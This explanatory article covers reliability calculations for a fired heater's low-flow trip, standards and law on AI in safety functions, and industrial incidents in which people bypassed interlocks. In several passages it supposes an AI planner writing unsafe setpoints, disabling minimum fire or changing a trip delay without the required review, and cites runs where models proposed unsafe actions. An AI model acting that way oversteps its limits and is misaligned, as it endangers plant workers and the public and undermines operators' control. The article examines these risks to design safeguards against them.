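A fuel valve that has stuck open looks normal while the heater is running. Unless the trip's own diagnostics detect the fault, it stays hidden until somebody tests the trip or the flow drops. Call the rate of these undetected dangerous failures λ and the interval between tests T. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. The share of time for which the trip is out of action is therefore roughly

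*PFD = λ × T / 2*

Lundteigen and Rausand's university lecture slides, *Chapter 8. PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, give the general formula as the failure rate multiplied by the average downtime.

If λ is 0.000001 per hour, the trip develops a hidden dangerous fault about once in 114 years. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band. Allowing 72 hours to repair each fault would add only 0.00007, because faults are rare.

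The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. Marszal gives the example of a technician who checks a level switch by lifting its float with a piece of wood. The switch passes even if the float has a hole in it and would sink in service. Faults like this build up over the life of the equipment. If yearly tests missed a tenth of the trip's dangerous failures and the equipment stayed in place for 20 years, the average PFD would be about 0.013, which is only SIL 1.

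### Adding the planner

Now suppose that a planner sets the flow, and that about nine times a year it writes a value low enough to overheat the tubes. Minimum fire deals with nine in ten of these errors, so they add 0.9 demands a year on the trip. With the 0.1 from the pump, the trip faces one demand a year:

*1 per year × 0.0044 = 0.0044 tube ruptures per year*

The risk is ten times higher, at about one rupture in 230 years, although the trip is as reliable as before. If the planner could also disable minimum fire, less than one error a year would have the same effect.

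A smaller increase is easier to miss because LOPA examines one cause at a time. If the planner added only one demand in ten years, the pump scenario and the planner scenario would each come to 0.00044 and pass, but their total of 0.00088 would be over the limit. The trip would need a factor of 400, which is still within the SIL 2 band, so a plant that checked only the SIL would find nothing wrong. Marszal of Kenexis describes a later step called rationalisation, in which some companies check each safety function against all the scenarios that rely on it.

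With one demand a year, the trip needs a PFD of at most 0.0005 to meet the company's target, which requires a SIL 3 function. One way to achieve this is to add a second complete channel, from sensor to valve, so that either channel can shut off the fuel. If the two failed independently, their combined PFD would be about (λT)²/3, or 0.00003. But common-cause failures can disable both, and engineers usually express these as a fraction of the failure rate called beta. With a beta of 10 percent, common causes add 0.00044, bringing the total to about 0.00046. This just meets the target, and a third channel would barely lower the total.

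Testing the single channel every 1,000 hours would also reduce its calculated PFD to 0.0005. But if each test took the trip out of service for eight hours while the heater was running, testing would add 0.008 to the PFD, more than the shorter interval would remove. IEC also sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance for each SIL, so frequent testing alone may not be enough to qualify.

Reducing the number of demands is usually cheaper. On this heater, the company's target allows about 0.14 dangerous planner errors a year, or one every seven years, in addition to the pump failures. A fixed lower limit on the flow setpoint, built into the controller and well above the trip point, would block many of these errors. It would not block a setpoint that is above the limit but still too low for the burners' current output.

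A planner could also prevent demands, for example by suggesting a switch to the spare pump before the main one fails. Here it could prevent at most the 0.1 demands a year that the pump already causes, but the number it could add has no such limit.

### A 72-hour bypass

Plants sometimes have to bypass a trip to repair or test it while the process is running. Clause 11.8.4 of the 2016 edition requires them to define the longest time a bypass may last. Marszal of Kenexis traces the customary 72 hours to the working week, since if a device fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon, the repair can wait for Monday's day shift.

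A trip in bypass fails every demand, so the whole period counts towards its PFD. For one 72-hour bypass a year with nothing in the trip's place, the calculation is

*72 / 8,760 = 0.0082*

*0.0044 + 0.0082 = 0.0126*

Three days of bypass add almost twice as much to the trip's average probability of failure on demand as a full year of hidden faults. The bypass cuts the trip's risk reduction factor from 228 to 79, which lowers it from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

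Clause 11.8.5 requires the plant to provide a substitute for the trip. This is often an operator, who needs to know which measurement to watch, at what value to act, what to do, and whether there is enough time to do it. Marszal would never credit an operator with more than a tenfold risk reduction. The last row of the table assumes the full tenfold reduction.

| Yearly bypass | Trip's PFD | Ruptures a year at one demand in ten years | Ruptures a year at one demand a year |
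|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 | 0.00044 | 0.0044 |
| 72 hours, nothing in its place | 0.0126 | 0.0013 | 0.013 |
| 72 hours, operator ready to stop the fuel | 0.0052 | 0.00052 | 0.0052 |

Without a planner, the heater's risk slightly exceeds the company's limit of 0.0005, even with the operator. A planner that raises demands to one a year, combined with an uncovered bypass, increases the risk to almost 30 times the original figure.

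### What failure rate to assume for a planner

Under clause 8.2.2 of both editions of IEC 61511, a plant may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 per hour for a BPCS that was not built to the standard. This is 0.0876 a year, or about one failure in 11 years, and most companies round it to 0.1 a year.

Engineers complain about this clause in LOPA meetings, and Marszal of Kenexis agrees that the figure is pessimistic for an ordinary control loop. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten such failures a year, which is more than most plants experience. He still defends the figure because a rate below 0.00001 per hour falls in the SIL 1 band for controllers, so anyone who assumes one is claiming a safety-grade controller without having done the work to build it. Changes to ordinary loops also tend to escape formal review, and an operator may leave a loop in manual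 before an upset. A plant that wants to use a lower figure can try to prove it through detailed analysis, which may mean designing the loop to a SIL.

If the planner counts as part of the BPCS, as it does on a cautious reading, a plant may not assume that it makes fewer than 0.0876 errors a year. The clause is not evidence that a planner actually performs that well. Marszal can call the figure pessimistic because engineers have long experience of how often control loops fail, but they have no comparable experience with a newly installed planner.

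The heater's allowance is 0.14 dangerous errors a year. A planner that writes a setpoint every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so at most one in roughly 740,000 can be dangerous after the validator has checked it. In Schall's fault scenarios, models proposed unsafe actions in at least 10 percent of runs. Routine operation should be much easier, but the validator would still have to stop nearly every dangerous decision.

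Showing that a planner meets the target would also take a long time. By a standard statistical rule, if no errors occur in *n* years, the true rate is below about 3/*n* a year with 95 percent confidence. For a rate of 0.14, that means about 21 years without a dangerous setpoint. Twenty-one similar heaters could supply that evidence in one year. A plant could collect it safely by running the planner in advisory mode and recording the setpoints it would have written, although the results would not include the effects of the planner's actions on the process.

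Until it has such evidence, the plant should assume a higher error rate and check that the heater's other protections are sufficient at that rate. The 0.1 a year that the company's LOPA standard lists for control loops would be a guess if applied to the planner.

### When demands come more than once a year

IEC's 2016 definitions, as Marszal of Kenexis reads them out, put the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. Above that, multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) soon gives impossible answers. With ten demands a year on the heater's trip, it gives 0.044 ruptures a year. The actual rate cannot be that high, because the trip develops a hidden dangerous fault only 0.0088 times a year and prevents every rupture while it works. According to a note in IEC's 2003 edition, when demands are frequent, the accident rate cannot exceed the safety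 function's own dangerous failure rate.

A better estimate multiplies the failure rate by the chance that a demand arrives before the next test. If D is the number of demands a year, T is the test interval in years and λ is now the failure rate per year, then

*accident frequency = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]*

This assumes that demands arrive at random and that each test or accident leads to an immediate repair.

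| Demands a year | Ruptures a year by simple multiplication | Ruptures a year by the better estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00042 |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0079 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.0087 |

At one demand a year, the simple method already overestimates the risk by about a third, which errs on the safe side. As demands become more frequent, the accident rate levels off, but at 20 times the heater's original risk. More frequent tests then help little unless they outnumber the demands, because a demand will usually expose the fault before a test does.

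In high-demand operation, the SIL depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour. The heater's trip has a rate of exactly 0.000001 per hour, which is SIL 1 on this scale, although the same equipment is SIL 2 when demands are rare. Keeping ruptures below 0.0005 a year under constant demands would require a failure rate of about 0.00000006 per hour, which is SIL 3.

Marszal considers the one-year boundary technically wrong because it assumes a test about once a year, when the choice should depend on whether tests or demands come more often. A batch plant that tests a trip before each of its ten daily batches could have several demands a year and still use the PFD. A trip with one demand a year that is tested only every ten years is low demand by definition, but any fault will probably show up during a demand before it shows up in a test.

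A validator will probably operate in high-demand mode from the start. If the planner proposes something dangerous every week, the validator faces 52 demands a year. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) based on yearly tests would then be a poor measure of its performance. The plant would need to know how often the validator breaks down and how many dangerous proposals its rules fail to cover.

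### What the multiplication leaves out

The λ in the PFD formula covers only random hardware failures, such as a worn valve. IEC calls errors in design, software or procedures systematic failures and says they "cannot be statistically quantified", because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. A planner's bad setpoint is closer to a systematic failure. Engineers can still count such errors and use the average rate in a LOPA, but that rate holds only while the planner works under conditions similar to those in which the errors were counted.

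Dependence between the planner's errors and the trip's failures can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose dirt plugging both flow meters causes 2 percent of the planner's bad setpoints. The trip cannot respond in those cases, so its real chance of failing when the planner makes an error is about 0.024, more than five times the calculated PFD. For this reason, Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, recommend the average PFD for functions that operate independently of the control system. Functions that share equipment with it need a fault tree instead. IEC's 2003 edition also warns that engineers may not recognise common causes until they have designed the protections, and requires them to reconsider the SIL then. Adding a planner to an existing plant is a good reason to reconsider the SIL again.

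Errors may also cluster. If a working trip stops the first of several bad setpoints in one night, it will probably stop the rest. Clustering is more dangerous when the errors coincide with a weakness in the protection. For instance, work on a flow meter may give the planner strange readings while the trip is in bypass. If a tenth of the trip's yearly demand fell within an uncovered 72-hour bypass, the heater would have about 0.1 ruptures a year, eight times the figure in the bypass table. Suspending the planner's write access during every bypass would prevent this with little downside.

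Finally, the calculation assumes that the planner stays the same from year to year. A new model version may make different mistakes, so the old version's record is only weak evidence of how the new one will behave. A company that changed versions every six months would need about 42 similar heaters to collect 21 heater-years of experience before the next change.

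## Standards and law on AI inside a safety function

IEC 61511 has no rules written for AI. The most detailed official text on AI and safety equipment is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469. It gives guidance, not requirements, so a plant can't formally comply with it or violate it. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text as an Indian standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

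### Three uses of AI

ISO/IEC distinguish three ways AI can relate to a safety function. The last column gives the "usage level" that best fits each heater example.

| Use | On the fired heater | Usage level |
|---|---|---|
| AI inside a safety function | A trained model decides when to close the fuel valve | A |
| A conventional safety function guarding AI-controlled equipment | A planner sets the flow, and the ordinary low-flow trip shuts off the fuel if the flow drops too far | C or D |
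| AI used to develop a safety function | A coding assistant writes the trip's program | B |

In the second case, independent protections limit what the planner can do. The planner performs no safety function, so it needs no SIL of its own, but the trip must be good enough for a heater that a planner runs.

Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. ISO/IEC's example is AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system, as the heater's planner did in the risk calculation. Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated it well enough and controlled its behaviour. A planner that only reads exported data is probably at level D. One that writes setpoints is at level C, unless fixed limits in the controller prevent it from ever causing a demand.

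TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II needs extra methods as well, but engineers can identify them.
- Class III is technology for which nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

One product can contain parts from different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, explains that a deep-learning system is too complex to describe in full, which makes it hard to evaluate. A large language model would probably be class III.

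In the example table reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, class III technology has no known route to sufficient risk reduction at levels A, B or C. The existing methods apply only at level D. A plant with a level C planner should therefore claim no reliability for it. The plant can design the trip for the highest demand rate the planner could plausibly cause, or restrict the planner until it can't cause demands at all.

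### Backups, limits and voting

TR 5469 advises developers to build systems that tolerate AI failures, instead of relying only on better AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition lists three arrangements for doing this, which engineers can combine.

The first is a backup without AI. A monitor watches the AI's inputs or outputs and switches to a conventional controller or cuts the power when something looks wrong. Simple limits on each input will probably miss situations that the training data did not cover, because every reading can be normal even when the combination is new. The monitor also has to switch early enough for the backup to reach a safe state. On the heater, it would have to allow for the heat left in the firebox after the fuel stops.

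Another option is a supervisory function, sometimes called a safety cage, that keeps the AI's output within safe limits. If the limits are too tight, the AI adds nothing beyond what the limiter already does. Rosenthal's distillation column came close to this when the check rejected 11 of the model's 12 proposals. A fixed range also usually doesn't suit a process that responds slowly, because the same fuel flow can be safe when the tubes are cool and dangerous when they are hot. For such processes, engineers can calculate a region of states that the plant will not leave as long as a conventional controller takes over at the region's edge.

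In the third arrangement, several models answer the same question and a voter combines their answers. This works only if the models fail in different ways, so developers should use different teams, training data, sensors and hardware. That would be difficult with language models because they are trained on much of the same public text. Three planners that read one faulty flow meter may well also make the same mistake.

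### What IEC 61508 says about AI

IEC based IEC 61511 on IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, Table A.2 of the software part rates design techniques for each SIL, including the use of artificial intelligence for fault correction. *AI at work* (2021) reports that IEC neither recommends this technique nor advises against it at SIL 1. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that the technique is rated "NR", for "not recommended", at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

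Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, explains that "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique rather than a ban, and that anyone who uses it anyway should justify the choice. Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, point out that the row concerns only AI that reacts to faults in the control system, which would make the system unpredictable. They regard AI that performs the system's normal function as a separate matter.

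*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) takes a stricter view of the same edition and treats repeated learning as a form of dynamic reconfiguration, another technique that IEC advises against at SIL 2 and above. This classification is reasonable for a model that keeps learning in service but less convincing for one that engineers freeze after training. IEC's explanatory text calls AI a very efficient aid to predicting and correcting faults, but it refers to rules that engineers derive directly from a specification and check against it, and no one builds a language model that way.

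### Specified and verifiable behaviour

The rest of IEC 61508 is a bigger obstacle than Table A.2, because it depends on engineers specifying what the software must do and then verifying that it does it. Lundteigen's example requirements are that the software trips the reactor on high pressure, that the trip takes no more than 500 milliseconds, and that an invalid pressure signal puts the system in a predefined safe state. A tester can pass or fail the software on each requirement, and a reviewer can find the code that implements it. If a developer put the same requirements in a language model's prompt, a reviewer could not trace them to a part of the model that guarantees they are met.

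An annex to TR 5469 goes through IEC 61508's software techniques one by one. Many carry over to AI, including simulation and black-box testing, in which testers look only at inputs and outputs. Others carry over only in part. Coding standards suit the libraries that run a model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself, and formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system. The annex also notes that a goal such as detecting every pedestrian is hard to turn into a complete specification, because it is easy to overlook cases such as a person in a wheelchair. Detecting every dangerous loss of cooling is hard to specify for the same reason. At Martinez, the trip's designers had specified low flow at the meter, which did not cover liquid leaving the pipe downstream of the meter.

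Braband and Schäbe propose judging AI statistically, with its errors counted against the dangerous failure rate that the SIL allows for random failures. The assessor would then need access to the model, training data that represents the conditions of use, and an error probability that engineers can calculate. A plant that rents a language model from a cloud provider is unlikely to have any of the three.

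The alternative is a long record without failures. Braband and Schäbe calculate that this would take 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, or about 340 and 34,000 years for a single heater. Their SIL 1 figure looks strict, because the upper limit for SIL 1 is 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, and the usual statistical rule would require only 300,000 hours to show that. Even this is 34 years for one heater, and few suppliers keep a language model unchanged for a tenth of that time.

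*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends giving up fixed lists of measures for each SIL. Developers would instead write an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures they chose are sufficient for a particular system. The researchers discussed the idea at a workshop with industry experts, German accident insurers and members of standards committees, but did not test it in practice. The approach would suit unusual technology better than fixed lists do, but it depends heavily on assessors who can recognise a weak argument.

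### The next editions

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is due to follow TR 5469, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A joint group from the AI and functional safety committees is writing it, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, so the full series will probably not be published soon.

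The third edition of IEC 61508 is much closer to publication. The IEC closed voting on the general part (IEC, 2026) and the software part (IEC, 2026) on November 13, 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft sent to national committees in February 2025, applies by itself to class I software, but to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. For class III, it allows a SIL for the hardware that runs the software but offers no route to one for the software itself. If IEC kept this wording, the maker of a class II device may have to wait for TS 22440, and the standard would still provide no way to use a language model in a trip.

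The new software part will also contain requirements for offline support tools, the programs developers use to write and test safety software. These requirements could well cover a coding assistant. The IEC 61511 committee is working on a new edition, which had not replaced the 2016 text by February 2026.

### European law

Standards are voluntary unless a law, permit or contract requires them, but legislation binds companies directly. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from January 20, 2027, and counts software as a possible safety component. If a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, its manufacturer can't certify it alone and must involve a notified body, an independent assessor appointed by a member state. The same applies to machinery with such a system built in.

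It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. The regulation also covers self-evolving control systems outside the safety function. They must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. These rules could affect a planner that a manufacturer builds into a packaging line or a compressor. A fired heater is mainly pressure equipment, which has its own EU law.

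The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI safety components as high-risk by two routes. The first covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not those used in running refineries or chemical works. The second covers safety components of products, including pressure equipment, for which existing EU law requires an outside assessment. A model inside the heater's low-flow trip might be high-risk by the second route.

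It is harder to tell whether a planner is a safety component under the Act. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a planner that runs a waterworks. But one of the Act's recitals describes safety components of critical infrastructure as protective systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. On that narrower reading, only the pressure monitor, not the planner, is high-risk. A utility should get legal advice before relying on that reading.

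Suppliers of high-risk AI must manage its risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Operators must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the AI, and keep the logs for at least six months. For critical infrastructure, the supplier normally carries out the conformity assessment itself.

| Law | Who it binds | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
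| Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | January 20, 2027 |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Suppliers and operators | Originally August 2, 2026; by December 2, 2027 under the proposed delay |
| AI Act, safety components of products | Suppliers and operators | Originally August 2, 2027; by August 2, 2028 under the proposed delay |
| US process safety management rule | Employers | In force since 1992 |

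The European Commission proposed the later AI Act dates in November 2025. Under the original timetable, the duties for critical infrastructure began in August 2026, so operators should check the Act's current text before relying on the later dates.

### American rules on changing an interlock

The process safety management rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies to plants that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals. It requires employers to document interlocks as part of the plant's safety systems, and to inspect and test them, but it doesn't mention AI.

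Employers must also have a written procedure for any change to technology, equipment or operating procedures, except a like-for-like replacement. Before the change, they must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. They must train affected workers before starting up the changed process. The Environmental Protection Agency has a very similar rule to protect the public around such plants.

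An engineer who wants to lengthen the heater's trip delay therefore needs a review first. A planner that changed the delay without that review would put the employer in breach. Moving the outlet temperature within its documented safe limits is ordinary operation and needs no review. Installing the planner or widening its limits probably requires one, as does adopting a new model version, which is hardly a like-for-like replacement.

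### AI detection and fixed trips

The best argument for AI inside a safety function is that no simple measurement can detect some dangers, such as a person walking into a danger zone or a flange leaking. A trained model may recognise both from camera images, and TR 5469 presents such new ways of reducing risk as the reason to consider AI.

Martinez supports this argument less than it seems to, because a fixed trip on tube temperature could have shut off the fuel without any AI. Most of the heater's temperature indicators were already in alarm. A model trained on the normal relationship between fuel, flow and tube temperature might also have noticed what the low-flow trip missed.

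The case for letting only deterministic logic trip a plant is that engineers can state exactly when it will act, test it and estimate how often it will fail. Anton Alexeev, in Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), writes that nobody has settled how much testing a non-deterministic algorithm needs, and suggests that the subject is far from ready. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. A model in charge of a trip could fail to trigger it when needed, and a fluent explanation might make the operators slower to intervene.

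Much of the disagreement disappears if AI can trigger a trip but never prevent one. The fixed logic would still close the fuel valve on low flow, and would also close it when a separate detection model signaled danger. If the model missed a hazard, the heater would be as well protected as it would be without the model. The main drawback would be unnecessary trips, so a plant might first connect the model to an alarm.

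However, the plant could not count this extra detection in its risk calculation. A model credited with risk reduction becomes part of the safety function and has to meet its SIL. A small model trained for one kind of detection might eventually do so. AI would not improve a trip that compares one measured flow with one limit.

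## How interlocks get bypassed

The heater's low-flow trip can protect the tubes only while it is in service. Technicians occasionally have to bypass it for tests and repairs, and operators at some plants have bypassed similar protections to keep production going.

### What the standard allows

The heater's trip needs a test every year, but a refinery unit may run for several years between planned shutdowns. Technicians must therefore test the trip while the burners are lit, and a test that makes the flow meter read low will shut the heater down unless they bypass the trip first. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires facilities for on-line testing wherever tests are due more often than planned shutdowns. Repairs to a running heater raise the same problem.

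Under the 2003 edition of the IEC standard, designers must minimise the need for bypasses while the unit is running and protect bypass switches with key locks or passwords. A bypass should not disable alarms or the manual shutdown. An alarm or a procedure must alert the operator to every bypass, and operators need training in when they may use one.

The 2003 edition's clause on testing and bypass facilities set no time limit. Clause 11.8.4 of the 2016 edition requires one, and Marszal of Kenexis advises taking it from the trip's reliability calculation. The limit for a repair is the repair time that the engineers assumed in that calculation, and the limit for a test is the test length they assumed. Engineers often call the assumed repair time the mean repair time, although Marszal says they nearly always intend it as a maximum. A plant that treated 72 hours as an average could let one bypass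 run for a week as long as the others were short. Even one uncovered 72-hour bypass each year was enough to lower the heater's trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

Forcing is a software bypass. An engineer holds a signal in the safety PLC at a chosen value, whatever the sensor or program produces, so a level reading forced to 50 percent stays there even if the tank overflows. Marszal reads clause 11.8.6 of the 2016 edition as barring forcing as part of application programs and operating procedures, but allowing it during maintenance if the plant has a written procedure and controls who has access. The 2003 edition also requires each force to be announced or to set off an alarm.

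Marszal recalls that forcing signals was strictly forbidden when he began programming PLCs, but he now calls it "kind of a non-event". That change deserves some caution because an engineering tool may be able to force signals that nobody meant to bypass, whereas a bypass switch disables only what its designers chose.

### One bypass on the heater, from request to removal

Suppose the trip's flow meter has become erratic and a technician wants to replace it while the heater runs. Marszal recommends treating every bypass as a temporary change and handling it in the plant's management-of-change software. Kenexis sells such software, but a plant could follow the same steps on paper.

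In the request, the technician names the trip, the reason and the expected duration, which here is four hours. An engineer then assesses the risk, using a checklist or a fuller hazard study. On this heater, the engineer would want to know whether minimum fire is working and whether anyone plans to work on the pumps that afternoon.

Compensating measures come next, to protect the heater while the trip is bypassed. The best substitute is another device that does the same job. This heater has none, so an operator is told to watch the control loop's flow meter and press the manual shutdown button if the flow falls below a stated value. Because the control loop relies on the same meter, the instructions also give a tube temperature at which to press the button.

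The engineer has to check that a person can respond in time. In the earlier example, a tube burst 900 seconds after the pump failed, and everything except the trip's deliberate delay took 160 seconds. That leaves the operator 740 seconds, or about 12 minutes, to notice the low flow and act. Twelve minutes is plenty for someone with no other duties, but perhaps not for someone also handling an upset in the next unit.

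Instrument engineers, operations staff and management may all have to approve the request before anyone activates the bypass. When the new meter is in place, the technician tests it, removes the bypass and closes the request. Until then, the software lists the bypass as active, and it can email the people responsible if the time runs out.

Marszal points out that Clause 11.8.4 does not specify what happens if the repair is still unfinished at that point. The plant could make a fresh assessment and get new approvals, or shut the heater down. An automatic extension would defeat the purpose of the limit.

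### Formosa Plastics, Illiopolis, 2004

Shortly after 10:30 p.m. on April 23, 2004, about 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped from a reactor at Formosa Plastics' plant in Illiopolis, Illinois. Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, is highly flammable, and the cloud exploded within about five minutes. Five workers died and three were severely injured. The operator who had probably released the vinyl chloride was among the dead, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs the "most likely" sequence from the wreckage and survivors' accounts.

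Each reactor had a valve at the bottom, and an interlock held it shut whenever the pressure inside the reactor was above 10 psi. If a reaction was getting out of control, the emergency procedure called for operators to connect the reactor to an empty one through this valve. The pressure would already be well above 10 psi, so the interlock would keep the valve shut. The plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, therefore added an emergency air supply that operators could use to open the valve anyway.

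The operator was cleaning reactor D306 and needed to drain the wash water. He apparently went by mistake to D310, which was in the same position in another group of reactors and was in the middle of a batch at about 70 psi. The interlock kept its valve shut. The reactor's pressure was displayed only on the floor above, and operators did not normally carry radios. He probably thought the valve was faulty and used the emergency air supply to open it.

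He did not ask for the permission that the procedure required, and nothing alerted anyone else to the bypass. The operators upstairs probably assumed that equipment had failed. They stayed to relieve the pressure in the reactor instead of evacuating, and were still at the controls when the vapour ignited.

The danger of this bypass was already known. In 1992, a hazard analysis team at Borden recommended that a supervisor witness every interlock bypass and that the emergency air supply require a supervisor's key, but Borden did neither. A second team in 1999 recognised that opening the wrong valve could have severe consequences, but judged the interlock, procedures and training sufficient. Formosa bought the plant in 2002 and eliminated the position of group leader, held by experienced workers who had been available to advise operators about such bypasses.

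About two months before the explosion, another operator at Illiopolis used the emergency air without authorisation and emptied a working reactor into the wrong vessel. The plant retrained its operators and set an April 1 deadline for a more secure design. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the fatal explosion happened 22 days after the deadline.

The CSB concluded that the interlock would probably not have qualified as an independent protection layer in a layer of protection analysis, because its bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and untraceable. This would be true even if the valve and pressure sensor worked perfectly. A plant's risk calculation therefore has to cover how people can bypass a protection as well as how often its parts fail.

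After the explosion, three other Formosa plants introduced written bypass permits that required a manager's signature, alternative safeguards and a review every 24 hours. The CSB believes that such a policy, combined with physical control over the emergency air hoses, would probably have prevented the deaths.

Physical controls can fail too. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City in May 2005, each reactor valve had two locks, with one key for the cleaning operator and the other for the control room operator. The control room operator handed over the second key, as the policy required. This ensured that both operators knew about the job, but only the cleaning operator was at the valve. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor and opened both locks, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

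### Bayer CropScience, Institute, 2008

At Illiopolis, an operator used an emergency bypass on the wrong reactor. At Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, some operators routinely bypassed an interlock during startup.

On August 28, 2008, a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater exploded there, killing two workers. Eight other people were treated for possible chemical exposure, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The treater broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. This reaction gives off heat, which is manageable when small amounts of methomyl enter a large volume of solvent hot enough to break them down immediately. In a cold vessel, the methomyl builds up and can later decompose all at once.

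Three interlocks were supposed to keep the feed valve closed until conditions were right. According to CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), two of them were in bypass that night:

| Interlock | What it required before feeding | State on the night | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum temperature | Contents at operating temperature, about 135 °C | In bypass | Operators were used to bypassing it because the heater was too weak |
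| Minimum circulation | Liquid flowing through the heating and cooling loop | In bypass | Computer programmers had left it that way |
| Maximum pressure | Pressure below a set limit | CSB reports no bypass | |

The heater could reach only about 130 °C, so some operators bypassed the temperature interlock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of its target and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. This had worked on earlier start-ups because the vessel already held plenty of hot solvent. Each success probably made the practice seem safer, though it was little evidence of what would happen in a cold vessel. A stronger heater, or a formal review of the temperature limit, would have removed the reason for the bypass.

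On this start-up, the staff had not filled the vessel with solvent or heated it. The feed they started at about 4 a.m. contained up to 40 percent methomyl instead of the usual 22. Laboratory results had shown a problem upstream, but the staff had not reviewed them. That evening the temperature began to rise. The operator at the controls thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat came from the reaction. A pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to check it. They were near the vessel when it exploded at 10:33.

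The safety interlocks were protected by a password that the operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass protections that were troublesome during start-up. Anyone at the screen could then use the supervisor's access.

The vessel's pressure relief system was nominally a separate protection, but its designers had assumed that the interlocks would be active, so the bypasses also left the vessel without adequate relief. The relief system opened, but the gas formed faster than it could escape. Bayer's 2005 hazard analysis had also assumed that the temperature interlock would work. CSB recommended that the company's future analyses specifically examine the risk of someone intentionally bypassing a safeguard.

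The interlocks also acted on the ordinary feed control valve, which the operator could open manually. Bayer's hazard analysis had noted that the unit had no SIS. A separate SIS with its own shutoff valve could have stopped the feed even with both interlocks in bypass. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 also addresses the programmers' oversight by requiring a plant, after validating a SIS, to return every bypass to its normal position and remove every force before the hazard is present.

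### Wrong settings and diverted flow

An interlock can fail even when nobody has bypassed it. CSB (2022) reports that a low-flow interlock on a fired heater operated by Delek did not work because it was "improperly set". A tube ruptured, and the burners ignited the escaping naphtha. The heater also had no instruments to measure the temperature of the tube metal. Such instruments might have revealed the overheating.

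A trip setting can be wrong from installation or become wrong through a later change. A wrong setting is probably harder to notice than a bypass, because the trip looks normal on the screen and will pass a test that uses the same wrong number. For changes to a SIS, the 2003 edition of the IEC standard requires an analysis of the effect on safety, authorisation before work starts, and a record of the reason and the approvals. Technicians can compare the live setting with that record at each test.

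The open valve at Martinez kept the heater's trip from detecting the low flow, without changing anything in the safety system. A high-temperature interlock on the piping after the heater did not act either. CSB explains that any diverted liquid would have rejoined the piping upstream of that interlock's instruments, so they would have measured a mixture of heated and unheated liquid, probably much cooler than the liquid leaving the tubes.

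Marathon had searched for such diversions after a similar accident at another of its refineries in 2018, but CSB found that the search had missed this one. No bypass register would have listed it, because nobody had changed the interlocks.

### Nuisance trips

A nuisance trip shuts equipment down when nothing dangerous is happening. A failing flow meter on the heater could cause one, and the operators would face an expensive restart. After three false trips, they may expect the next one to be false too and look for a way to avoid it.

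*Safety System Complexity* (Parham, 2026) reports that nuisance trips have increased and cause unplanned downtime, but the abstract gives no figures. Nuisance trips often have causes a plant can fix, such as a bad sensor or a limit set too close to normal operation. IEC's 2003 edition requires plants to monitor and analyse the causes of false trips. This is partly a safety measure, since people have little reason to disable a trip that rarely acts without cause.

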